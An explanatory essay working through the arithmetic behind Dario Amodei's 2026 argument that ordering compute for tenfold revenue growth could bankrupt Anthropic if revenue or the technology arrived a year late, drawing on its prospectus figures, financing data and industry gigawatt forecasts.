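# Dario Amodei's bankruptcy argument for limiting Anthropic's compute spending

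## What Amodei said, and the background needed to follow it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but Anthropic buys less computing capacity than that forecast seems to call for. In February 2026 he explained why. An AI company has to order capacity a year or two before it knows how much customers will pay for it, he argued, and a company that orders for its most hopeful forecast can go bankrupt if the revenue comes in late.

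Amodei made the argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 13 February 2026, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) covered it in Fortune the next day. Copies of that article saved in September 2026 show September headlines around the text, which has led people to misdate the remark.

### The exchange with Patel

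Amodei had just guessed that there was about a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, meaning AI that matches Nobel-level experts and runs as millions of copies. Patel estimated that the market for it would be worth trillions of dollars. He asked why Anthropic was treating restrained spending as a virtue, since anyone who believed the forecast should want the biggest data center they could buy.

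Amodei replied that he was more confident about the technology than about the income, which might lag it by one or two years, or at most five. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the previous three years. Two more years of that growth, he said, would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in principle contract for a matching amount of compute. "I can't buy $1 trillion a year of compute in 2027," Amodei said, although part of him wondered whether the tenfold growth would continue. "If I'm just off by a year in that rate of growth," he added, or if revenue grew fivefold a year rather than tenfold, "then you go bankrupt."

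That sentence is easy to misread out of context. Bankruptcy follows only if Anthropic commits to about $1 trillion a year of compute because it forecasts tenfold growth, and the growth then comes late or runs slower. Without that purchase, nothing in the argument leads to bankruptcy. A company that buys compute for fivefold growth and grows fivefold has no trillion-dollar bill to pay. Fortune's headline paired a forecast off by one year with the words about bankruptcy and left out the purchase, though Ma's article does quote the passage with the condition included.

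A few minutes later Amodei repeated the argument with a larger number. He gave two reasons why Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027. He said that the world could not produce that much, and that the country of geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead, in which case "you go bankrupt". In this version the technology is a year late, whereas in the first it was the revenue, but in both the oversized order causes the damage.

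Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute to do well in "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough to serve a full tenfold rise. He spoke of supporting revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars rather than the trillions. He said things would have to go "pretty badly" before Anthropic was in financial trouble, because it sells mainly to businesses, whose spending he considers less fickle than that of consumers, and has better margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) than its rivals. He also guessed that the growth curve would bend somewhat during 2026. This suggests that the trillion-dollar order was a thought experiment about where the curve would lead, rather than a plan he had seriously considered.

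Amodei would not give a figure for Anthropic's own compute. Patel suggested that Anthropic might be spending about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei answered only that "these numbers are too small". Listeners in February therefore could not check his "pretty badly" for themselves.

Amodei had made a similar case on 3 December 2025, in an interview at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), he spoke of a "real dilemma" because data centers are costly and take years to set up, while nobody can predict revenue. The newsletter Sources reported in *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* that he called the range of possible revenues a "cone of uncertainty", described how cautiously Anthropic buys compute within that range, and accused unnamed rivals of overreaching.

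### What Anthropic sells, and what it has to buy

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, mainly to businesses, though individuals can also subscribe. A bank or software firm might send Claude documents, questions or code and pay for the responses, often based on usage. Programmers use Claude Code, a product that writes and edits software. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier.

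*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, rent computers to it and compete with it. These figures slightly complicate Amodei's point about dependable business customers. A business may well be steadier than a consumer, but losing one of the five largest would noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue.

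Anthropic needs compute to serve these customers. Compute means the specialized chips that AI models run on, the data centers that house the chips, and the electricity that powers both. Anthropic uses it for training and inference. Training makes a model by running enormous quantities of text and practice tasks through it until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users, which is what customers pay for.

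Training and inference draw on the same stock of compute, so a wrong demand forecast affects both. Amodei told Patel that a company first decides how much compute to buy and how it intends to split it between the two, and demand then determines the actual split. If more customers arrive than expected, inference takes capacity away from research, and the company earns a good profit but its next model is worse. If fewer arrive, the researchers get the spare chips and the company loses money. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". On this account, a company can survive a modest error in either direction, since any spare capacity at least goes into better models. His bankruptcy case is an extreme version of overbuying, in which the unsold compute costs more than the company can pay.

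The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amodei estimated that a gigawatt of AI compute costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, and guessed that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026. He was doing the sums in his head, so the figures indicate only the rough scale.

Nobody can buy this much capacity at short notice, because someone has to find a site, secure the power, put up the buildings and obtain the chips. Amodei estimates that the lead time, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it, is one to two years, so in early 2026 he was already choosing Anthropic's compute for 2027. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from cloud companies, but it also plans to build. Ma noted that in November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of spending on American AI infrastructure,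 beginning with data centers in Texas and New York.

Data center builders want assurance that their tenants will stay, so AI companies make compute commitments, which are signed promises to pay for capacity in future years. Some commitments are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Fried pointed out that Anthropic's obligations run for years and include minimum payments, while many of its customers pay by usage and have made no commitment to keep buying. If those customers cut back, Anthropic's income falls at once but its minimum payments don't. Amodei's argument depends on this mismatch, and would be much weaker if Anthropic could cancel its orders as easily as its customers can cancel theirs.

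### Two ways of counting revenue

Amodei's $10 billion was "annualized revenue", also called run-rate revenue. A company calculates it by scaling up its revenue from a recent short period, often a month, to a full year. A firm that took in $1 billion in January has a run-rate of $12 billion, though it has not earned that much and may never do so. Recognized revenue, by contrast, is the amount a company books for a stated period under accounting rules, after it has delivered what the customer paid for.

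In a steady business the two figures nearly agree. In one that grows tenfold a year they are far apart. Suppose the run-rate starts the year at $1 billion and climbs smoothly to $10 billion by the end. After a fraction *t* of the year it stands at 10^*t* billion dollars, and the revenue for the whole year is the area under that curve:

∫₀¹ 10^*t* d*t* = 9 / ln 10 ≈ 3.9

The company finishes the year at a pace of $10 billion, having booked about $3.9 billion.

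Anthropic's numbers for 2026 have the same gap. In May it stated a run-rate of $47 billion, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investor analysis, used to value the company. Half a year at that rate would bring in $23.5 billion, but Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The two figures are compatible because the company was selling much less in January than in May.

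Run-rate is easy to confuse with actual revenue for a year. Ma wrote in Fortune that 2026 was "tracking around $10 billion", which sounds like an estimate for the year, but Amodei was describing the pace at which the year began. Both measures are useful for the bankruptcy argument. Run-rate better shows how fast demand is growing, and Amodei used it to state his record of tenfold growth. But a company has to pay its suppliers in cash, and one whose run-rate has only just reached $10 billion has collected much less than that over the preceding twelve months.

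### The prospectus

When Amodei spoke to Patel, Anthropic was a private company and published only the figures it chose to. It later decided to sell shares to the public, which an American company can do only after filing a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales. The prospectus must set out the company's accounts, its large obligations and the risks to the business. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice to that effect. But investors can sue over material misstatements, so a company is under much more legal pressure to be accurate in a prospectus than on a podcast.

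Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and filed the public version on 26 October. That version lacked full results for the third quarter, which had ended less than four weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed the suspicion that the company was hiding them and expected them in the next amendment. Anthropic published them on 2 November, reporting quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On 10 November, the company amended the filing again and announced that it would offer 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described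 the offering as the largest public stock offering ever. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The most useful part of the filing for Amodei's argument is the total Anthropic has promised to pay. As late as September, AllMind could find no audited figures in any public document, so it added up the compute commitments Anthropic had announced and got a total above $180 billion. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute and the infrastructure around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the difference may come from contracts signed in the meantime. Even so, anyone trying to judge in September whether Anthropic was buying cautiously would have been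 working from about a fifth of the total reported two months later.

The filing is only a partial check on Amodei's February argument, because its accounts stop at 30 September 2026 and his example concerned compute that would start at the end of 2027. It shows how much Anthropic has signed for, when the payments fall due and how fast revenue had grown by the autumn. When the shares began to trade, investors could still only forecast whether revenue would cover the later payments.

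## The arithmetic of the bankruptcy claim

Amodei's example assumes that Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year, from a run-rate of $10 billion in early 2026 to $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two. To match that growth, Anthropic would order $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027. Amodei told Patel that the order would really come to $5 trillion, because it would run for five years. With revenue of $10 billion a year, Anthropic would be promising to pay 500 times that amount.

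For simplicity, suppose the bill is fixed, compute is the only cost, and the company has no savings and pays no interest. Amodei mentioned three ways revenue might miss the forecast.

| What happens | Run-rate at end of 2027 | Share of forecast | Shortfall against the bill, per year | How far behind the tenfold path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, on time | $1,000 billion | all | none | on schedule |
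| Revenue slightly low | $800 billion | four-fifths | $200 billion | 5 weeks |
| Fivefold growth | $250 billion | a quarter | $750 billion | 7 months |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $100 billion | a tenth | $900 billion | 12 months |

The last column shows each miss as a delay. Revenue growing this fast would pass $800 billion only about five weeks before it reached $1 trillion.

### Why the errors are so large

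If revenue grows fivefold in a year instead of the planned tenfold, it reaches $50 billion instead of $100 billion, half the forecast. In the second year it again multiplies by half as much as planned, but from a base that is already half the planned size, so it ends at a quarter of the forecast. After a third year it would be at an eighth. In general, if a company plans for revenue to multiply by *g* each year and it actually multiplies by *h*, revenue after *n* years is (*h*/*g*)^*n* of the forecast.

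The exponent *n* is the lead time in years, which is why Amodei put so much weight on the one or two years it takes to get a data center. Suppose Anthropic planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold. If it could order compute six months ahead, it would still have about 71% of the revenue it expected when the compute came online. With the same forecasting error and two years' lead time, it would have 25%.

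By contrast, if Amodei's whole revenue curve slips by a year, revenue is a tenth of the forecast whether the company ordered compute one year ahead or three, because the curve rises tenfold every year. Most businesses grow too slowly for a year's delay to do this much damage. A firm that expects to grow 20% a year and runs a year late still has 83% of the revenue it planned for, which is usually survivable.

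### How much money each failure would take

If Anthropic's revenue falls short of its compute bill at the end of 2027, the company survives as long as someone covers its losses until revenue catches up. The risk of bankruptcy therefore depends on how large the accumulated loss becomes before it starts to shrink.

Let *R* be the run-rate at the end of 2027, *B* the yearly bill, and *g* the factor by which revenue multiplies each year from then on. After *t* years the run-rate is *R*·*g*^*t*. It equals the bill when

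*t* = ln(*B*/*R*) / ln *g*

and the revenue collected up to that moment is (*B* − *R*) / ln *g*. The accumulated loss is largest at that same moment, since every later month brings in more than it costs. So the most the company ever needs from outside is

peak gap = [*B* · ln(*B*/*R*) − (*B* − *R*)] / ln *g*

In the first case, growth is delayed by one year. Annual revenue is $100 billion at the start of 2028 and, if tenfold growth resumes, reaches $1 trillion at the end of the year, when it matches the compute bill. Over that year the company collects about $391 billion (900 / 2.303) and pays $1 trillion, leaving a gap of about $609 billion.

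Revenue on the fivefold path starts higher, at $250 billion, but grows more slowly. It reaches $1 trillion after ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 of a year, or a little over ten months. By then the company has paid $861 billion and collected $466 billion (750 / 1.609), so it needs about $395 billion to cover the difference.

Both answers assume that revenue keeps growing at full speed after the miss. This is optimistic, because revenue far below forecast may well mean that growth has slowed. Amodei himself told Patel that the curve could not go on forever because "the GDP is only so large". The same formula gives the gap for slower growth after 2027.

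| Run-rate at end of 2027 | Tenfold growth afterwards | Fivefold | Doubling | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | $33 billion | $200 billion every year |
| $250 billion | $276 billion | $395 billion | $918 billion | $750 billion every year |
| $100 billion | $609 billion | $871 billion | $2,023 billion | $900 billion every year |

If growth stalls for a year and revenue then only doubles annually, which would still be very fast for almost any other company, the money needed more than triples, and revenue takes over three years to reach the level of the bill. Amodei's "off by a year" is therefore worse than it looks if the delay is a sign that growth has slowed permanently, and somewhat milder if customers arrive twelve months later than planned.

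The example also assumes that payments for all the capacity start on the same day, but real capacity arrives in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how lenders paid for part of Anthropic's build-out, describes a New York data center site where rent begins as the developer finishes each building. If the trillion-dollar capacity came on evenly over 2028, the company would pay only $500 billion that year, and the gap after a one-year delay would fall from $609 billion to $109 billion. But a buyer who wanted everything running by the end of 2027 would have to take delivery during 2027. An even build-up over that year would add $500 billion of payments that the calculations above don't include, when the delayed company's revenue is at most $100 billion a year. Staging helps only if the buyer can delay the later stages once it sees that revenue is late.

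### Whether $800 billion would be fatal

The weakest part of the example is Amodei's claim that if revenue came to "even $800 billion", "no hedge on earth" could save a company with the trillion-dollar bill. A hedge is an arrangement that pays out when one's main bet goes wrong.

If revenue stops at $800 billion a year, the company loses $200 billion a year, or $1 trillion over the life of the contract. Amodei is probably right in that case, because few investors would cover such losses for a business that had stopped growing. But if revenue keeps growing and only doubles each year, it reaches $1 trillion a year after ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.32 of a year, or a little under four months. By then the company has paid $322 billion and collected $289 billion, so it needs to raise about $33 billion, at a time when its revenue is at least $800 billion a year and doubling annually. If tenfold growth continued,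 it would need only about $10 billion.

So the claim holds only if growth has nearly stopped or if investors have stopped funding AI companies altogether. Either could happen, and one might cause the other. But both conditions are much stronger than revenue being 20% below forecast, and Amodei didn't state them.

The example is also odd because the company spends $1 trillion on compute to support $1 trillion of revenue, which is why such a small miss looks dangerous. Even when the forecast is exactly right, nothing is left for salaries, and any shortfall is a loss. Amodei doesn't think the business works like this. In a simplified model he gave Patel a few minutes later, $100 billion of compute supported $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order about $667 billion of compute, and revenue of $800 billion would leave it $133 billion after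 paying for compute and before its other costs.

The larger failures remain after this correction, but the gaps are smaller. With a bill of $667 billion, the one-year delay leaves a gap of about $303 billion instead of $609 billion, and the fivefold path leaves about $147 billion instead of $395 billion. It seems fairest to treat the $800 billion remark as a passing exaggeration and judge the argument on the two cases Amodei returned to.

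### Whether anyone would lend that much

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its record share sale, according to CBS News, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. In the one-year-late case, Anthropic would lose about $74 billion in January 2028. A share sale as large as its record one would cover about five weeks of losses, and the company would need seven and a half of them within the year.

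The investment firm Cambridge Associates cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that all companies together will raise around $600 billion by selling new shares in 2026, including through initial public offerings. The delayed company would need to raise about that much by itself. Cambridge Associates also points out that $600 billion is less than 1% of the value of the American stock market. The money therefore exists, but investors would have to decide whether to move so much of it into one company that had just missed its forecast by 90%.

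The sums are less outlandish in proportion to revenue. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders relying on Anthropic's payments therefore put up more than five times its revenue. The delayed company would need about six times its $100 billion run-rate, and the fivefold company would need about 1.6 times its $250 billion run-rate. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast AI companies add compute.

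That evidence doesn't fully apply to a company in trouble. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips. For $30 billion of that, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the deployment, promised to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support to the loans for the data center buildings. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion had no such promise and charged 8.5% interest, while most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75%. Part of that difference reflects the fact that the unprotected lenders are repaid last.

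All of this debt also pays for chips or buildings, which the lenders can take and sell if Anthropic defaults. A company borrowing to cover a $609 billion gap would be paying rent on machines it didn't have enough demand to use. The new lenders would have no new machines to seize and could rely only on the forecast that had just failed. They might still lend, because a company whose sales have reached $100 billion and are visibly growing tenfold again has a good case. But it would have to make that case early in 2028, before most of the recovery, while losing more than $2 billion a day.

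Anthropic could sell shares instead, which can't cause a default but would dilute existing shareholders. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it began trading, so $609 billion of new shares would have equaled about 40% of its value at that price. After a miss of this size, the price would presumably be lower. The result might be nearly as bad as bankruptcy for the shareholders, but the company would keep operating.

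### The order that survives both failures

The separate cases all come down to one condition. At every date,

savings at the start + revenue so far − costs so far + money the company can still raise ≥ 0

The words "at every date" matter most here. On the fivefold path, total revenue overtakes total payments after about a year and a half, and the contract as a whole would be good. The company can still fail in its first ten months, while it waits for the $395 billion, because it can't pay its 2028 bills with revenue that arrives in 2029.

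The terms are also correlated. Bad revenue figures lower the second term and probably the fourth, because investors see the same figures. This correlation makes the condition stricter than it looks, and it is the best defense of Amodei's use of "bankrupt" where the arithmetic shows only a need for several hundred billion dollars.

Anthropic's prospectus contains a version of the same condition. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. The company also told them to expect its growth rate to decline over time. In the formula above, a lower growth rate means a smaller ln *g*, and the gap is inversely proportional to ln *g*, so halving ln *g* doubles the money needed.

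The condition can also be used to work out how large an order a company could place and still survive either of Amodei's failures. Amodei suggested a smaller figure for comparison when he asked Patel whether $1 trillion a year of compute brought substantially more gains than $300 billion. The table gives the peak gap for several sizes of bill under each failure, both if growth continues at the rate in Amodei's example and if revenue only doubles each year after 2027.

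| Yearly bill | A year late, then tenfold | A year late, then doubling | Fivefold throughout | Fivefold, then doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | none | none | none | none |
| $200 billion | $17 billion | $56 billion | none | none |
| $300 billion | $56 billion | $187 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| $500 billion | $176 billion | $584 billion | $60 billion | $139 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $609 billion | $2,023 billion | $395 billion | $918 billion |

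Raising the order from $300 billion to $1 trillion multiplies the bill by a little over three and the gap after a year's delay by almost eleven. The gap grows faster because the larger order costs more each month and the company's revenue takes longer to cover that cost.

Of the two failures, the delay sets the limit, because a company that could pay its compute bill after a lost year could easily pay it after fivefold growth. With no savings and no outside money, the largest safe bill is $100 billion a year, a tenth of what the optimistic forecast calls for. Savings raise that limit. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash on hand at about $131 billion in October 2026, before the share sale. A company that still had that much at the end of 2027 could survive a year's delay with a bill of about $430 billion if tenfold growth resumed, or about $260 billion if revenue only doubled each year. Salaries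 and other costs would lower both figures.

Amodei's own plan is to support revenue in the "hundreds of billions", which is a wide range. At the ratio in his simplified model, compute would take about two-thirds of revenue, so $300 billion of revenue means roughly $200 billion of compute a year. That bill passes the test, because even the harsher of the two delayed cases leaves a gap of $56 billion, less than Anthropic raised in a single share sale. A bill of $800 billion, which is also "hundreds of billions", would leave a gap of more than $400 billion after a year's delay, even if tenfold growth resumed immediately. The compute commitments Anthropic had signed by the autumn total $895.4 billion by Rijo's account, but they are spread over many years, and the total is less than a single year of the order in the example.

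No order above $100 billion a year is safe if revenue reaches $100 billion and stays there. With $131 billion saved and an annual bill of $260 billion, the company would run out of money in about ten months. Amodei didn't claim to have covered this case. He told Patel that any purchase meant accepting some risk that demand would exceed the compute and some risk that growth would be slow.

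## Why expect powerful AI soon and still not buy for it

Amodei's bankruptcy argument starts from the possibility that revenue arrives a year late. He takes that possibility seriously because he forecasts the technology and the revenue separately. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Patel that the "country of geniuses" could exist in one to two years, but that the trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or, less plausibly, five years later. He put the odds of getting the technology within ten years at 90% but gave no odds for the revenue.

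### Why revenue might lag behind the technology

Amodei described fast exponential growth in both the ability of the models and their diffusion through the economy, with diffusion trailing behind. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

Amodei's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own sales. Startups are many months ahead of large companies in using Claude Code, although it is easy to install and programmers at both could in principle start equally quickly. At a large company, lawyers review the purchase, a security team approves the software, and someone sets up accounts for everybody. Executives who don't follow AI closely need a reason to spend $50 million on it. Then they have to explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how 3,000 developers will start using the product. Amodei said Anthropic has conversations like this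 every day, even though many customers are cutting their usual purchasing steps short. He expects the country of geniuses to meet the same delays, though it might still be attractive enough to multiply revenue by three to ten a year from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no company has ever done.

Amodei also used the example of medicine. Even if AI could in theory invent a cure for every disease, someone would still have to do the biology, manufacture the drugs and get them through the regulators. He said it took a year and a half to get the Covid vaccine to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eliminate polio from the remotest parts of Africa after 50 years of having a vaccine. He called polio the most difficult case and doesn't expect most of the economy to be that slow.

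The medical examples show how long patients wait for a cure, so they are weaker evidence about Anthropic's revenue than they look. A drug company that uses Claude to search for a cure pays Anthropic during the search, possibly years before a regulator approves anything. The wait still affects Anthropic indirectly, since a drug company will spend less on research that pays off late. Slow purchasing departments delay Anthropic's revenue directly, but Amodei's evidence suggests that this delay is many months rather than five years. Even that is nearly enough for his argument, given how much damage a one-year delay does to a company that has ordered enough compute for tenfold growth.

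Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that taking on an AI worker should be easier than hiring a person, because the AI can read a company's entire message archive in minutes and share what its other copies know. A company can also copy a model it has already vetted, which avoids the risk of a bad hire. Companies put up with the trouble of hiring humans and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. If they aren't taking on AI at anything like that scale, the simplest explanation is that it can't yet do the work.

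This disagreement affects how much compute to order. If adoption is slow only because the models lack ability, revenue should follow soon after the ability arrives, and Amodei has to guess one date instead of two. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sided strongly with Amodei in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He predicted that even if AI companies never made another new model, people with ten years to adapt to the existing ones would automate most of today's white-collar digital tasks. All of that automation would come from diffusion, since the models would not have improved. Patel conceded to Amodei that diffusion might cause "a slight slowdown".

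### Patel's objection

Patel's main complaint was that Amodei's spending didn't fit his own forecast. AIs that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can would have a market worth trillions of dollars. If JPMorgan or Moderna were slow to use them, the AIs could start their own companies. Clinical trials would hold them up less than people expect, because most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and better researchers would presumably pick better drugs. An AI company could also use them for AI research, which requires no outside customers. Someone who believed all this would want the biggest data center available, and Patel said he would "happily buy" $5 trillion of compute to run these AIs. Amodei's purchases looked to him more like those of someone who thought the trillion-dollar market was ten years away.

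Many listeners took this as advice to gamble. A month later, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel complained that people had mocked him as a podcaster telling the head of a huge company to be reckless. He said he had been claiming that Amodei's statements were inconsistent, not that the geniuses were two years away. To answer Patel, Amodei therefore has to show that caution is sensible given his own forecast, not just that it is sensible in general.

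Anthropic might earn much less than the geniuses would be worth. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to the podcaster, argued in August 2026 that users keep most of the value AI creates. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he told the podcaster that the trading firm Jane Street and the social media company Meta gain far more from using the models than Anthropic earns in profit from selling them. But a company could collect a small share of the value and still cover its compute. In the same conversation, the podcaster supposed that one gigawatt could run about a million AI office workers, each producing $100,000 of work a year, or $100 billion in all. A fifth of that would be $20 billion, and a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year by Amodei's estimate. Buying too much compute is therefore a small risk if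 the geniuses exist and have work to do.

Amodei never directly answered the suggestion that the AI could found its own companies. Such companies would shorten the lag in software or finance, where a new firm needs little besides computers. But a new drug company would need the same trials and factories as an old one, and any company the AI founded would still have to go through its customers' purchasing departments.

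### Diminishing returns to research

Amodei replied that extra compute has diminishing returns for AI research. He asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would achieve substantially more than spending $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

He was relying on a regularity in how models improve. On many tasks, performance rises by about the same amount each time the compute used for training multiplies by the same factor. Researchers call this a log-linear relationship:

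performance = *a* + *b* · ln *C*

Here *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants for the task. Going from $90 billion to $300 billion of compute multiplies *C* by about 3.3, and so does going from $300 billion to $1 trillion. Both steps bring the same improvement, but the first costs an extra $210 billion a year and the second an extra $700 billion. Amodei's example was a company with $100 billion of compute that raises the share for research from 50% to 70%. It gets only 1.4 times as much training, and he thought the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers.

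The formula measures performance on tests, however, not what each extra point is worth. The last few points, which turn a clever assistant into a researcher that can work alone, might be worth more than all the earlier ones. Patel similarly said that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". Mowshowitz accepted that returns diminish but didn't think anyone who believed Anthropic's projections would care, because there would be plenty of profitable work for one more genius.

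Amodei's reply also concerns training a better model, while Patel was largely talking about running more copies of a good one. Twice the compute runs roughly twice as many copies. Each extra copy may add less too, but for a different reason, such as having to wait for laboratory results. In the comments on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Amodei more or less telling the columnist Ross Douthat that intelligence has diminishing returns because people still have to run experiments to confirm theories. If that is his view, his positions fit together better than Patel allowed. The models could be as capable as he predicts, but if millions of copies had to wait for the same cell cultures to grow, revenue would come more slowly and extra compute would be less useful.

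AI companies still seem to value extra research compute. Dylan Patel estimated in August that they put about 60% of their compute into research and training and 40% into serving customers. He also said that Anthropic had been moving compute toward research, even though it could earn several times the cost of that compute by selling access to it. A 60% share fits Amodei's rough figure of half, which he expected to vary. But it suggests that the diminishing returns he describes haven't yet gone very far.

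### Whether the compute exists

Amodei's first reason for not signing for $10 trillion of compute was that nobody could produce it, and he was right. He didn't say how many years the $10 trillion would cover, but if it covered five, like his trillion-dollar order, Anthropic would be spending $2 trillion a year. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 133 to 200 gigawatts. In August, Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, for a total of just over 200 by the end of 2028. Those figures imply a world total of roughly 105 gigawatts in mid-2027, which is less than Anthropic would have been ordering.

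Even the smaller order in the bankruptcy example was close to impossible. A trillion dollars a year buys 67 to 100 gigawatts, which is between half and three-quarters of the roughly 130 the world should have at the end of 2027. Mowshowitz doubted that so much compute was for sale, that Anthropic's credit was good enough to buy it, or that investors would have agreed. On this view, Anthropic either isn't confident enough to risk everything or isn't able to, and an outsider can't tell which. That weakens Patel's inference, because if Amodei couldn't have placed the order, the fact that he didn't isn't evidence about his timelines.

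Manufacturing limits don't explain why Anthropic didn't buy twice as much compute as it did, and those limits depend partly on what buyers order. According to *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026), a set of notes on Patel's March interview, the long-run bottleneck is chipmaking capacity rather than power or data centers. The main constraint is EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and come from the Dutch company ASML. Patel expected ASML to make about 100 of them in 2030. Earlier in 2026, Carl Zeiss, which supplies the mirrors, hadn't thought it would need to make enough for that many. Suppliers expand when they expect orders. If the people who forecast a country of geniuses order only enough for slower progress, suppliers will build only enough for slower progress, and caution like Amodei's will have caused some of the shortage he pointed to.

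### Buying for the wrong year

Amodei's second reason, that the geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, is his best reply to Patel. Mid-2027 was only about 16 months away when he spoke, and he gave about even odds of getting them within one to three years, so the AI would probably not exist when the contract began. His forecast is bold, but the range is far too wide for signing a contract that would ruin the company if the AI came a year late.

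Mowshowitz pointed out that the buyer is ruined only if it can't resell the compute for at least what it paid. In 2026 an ordinary buyer could have done so easily. Dylan Patel said in March that some AI labs were renting Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced several years earlier, for as much as $2.40 an hour, when it cost about $1.40 an hour to provide. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an Epoch AI analysis, found that demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But if the technology came late, the company in Amodei's example would be stuck with $2 trillion a year of compute. It would be selling when its rivals had suffered the same disappointment, and it would have more to sell than the whole world had been using, so resale would protect it much less than it protects a company with a modest surplus.

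Patel then asked why, if Amodei's range was one to three years, Anthropic didn't order compute for the end of that range. A buyer who doesn't know which year the technology will arrive can avoid buying too early by ordering for the latest one. Even on the slowest forecast, he argued, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029.

One answer follows from Amodei's earlier remarks about lead times, although he didn't give it himself. If capacity takes one to two years to obtain, Anthropic doesn't have to sign for 2029 until 2027 or early 2028, when it will know much more. The absence of a huge order in February 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what he expects for 2029. Waiting is risky, though, because other companies may reserve the equipment first. According to Dylan Patel, Google was already paying deposits in 2026 on power turbines for 2028 and 2029.

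### The industry's gigawatts

Amodei answered that the world was already building the compute Patel wanted. He said the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and about three times as much each year after that. The table compares his estimates with those Dylan Patel gave in August. The cost columns use Amodei's estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Year | Amodei, gigawatts built | Yearly cost | Dylan Patel, gigawatts added | Yearly cost |
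|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion | 30 | $300–450 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion | 50 | $500–750 billion |
| 2028 | 100 | $1.0–1.5 trillion | 70 | $0.7–1.05 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 | $3.0–4.5 trillion | 90–100 | $0.9–1.5 trillion |
| All four years | 440–455 | $4.4–6.8 trillion | 240–250 | $2.4–3.75 trillion |

Amodei concluded that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His calculation supports this for 2029, when the new capacity alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. For 2028, the total reaches that level only if one also counts the machines from earlier years and uses the high end of his price range.

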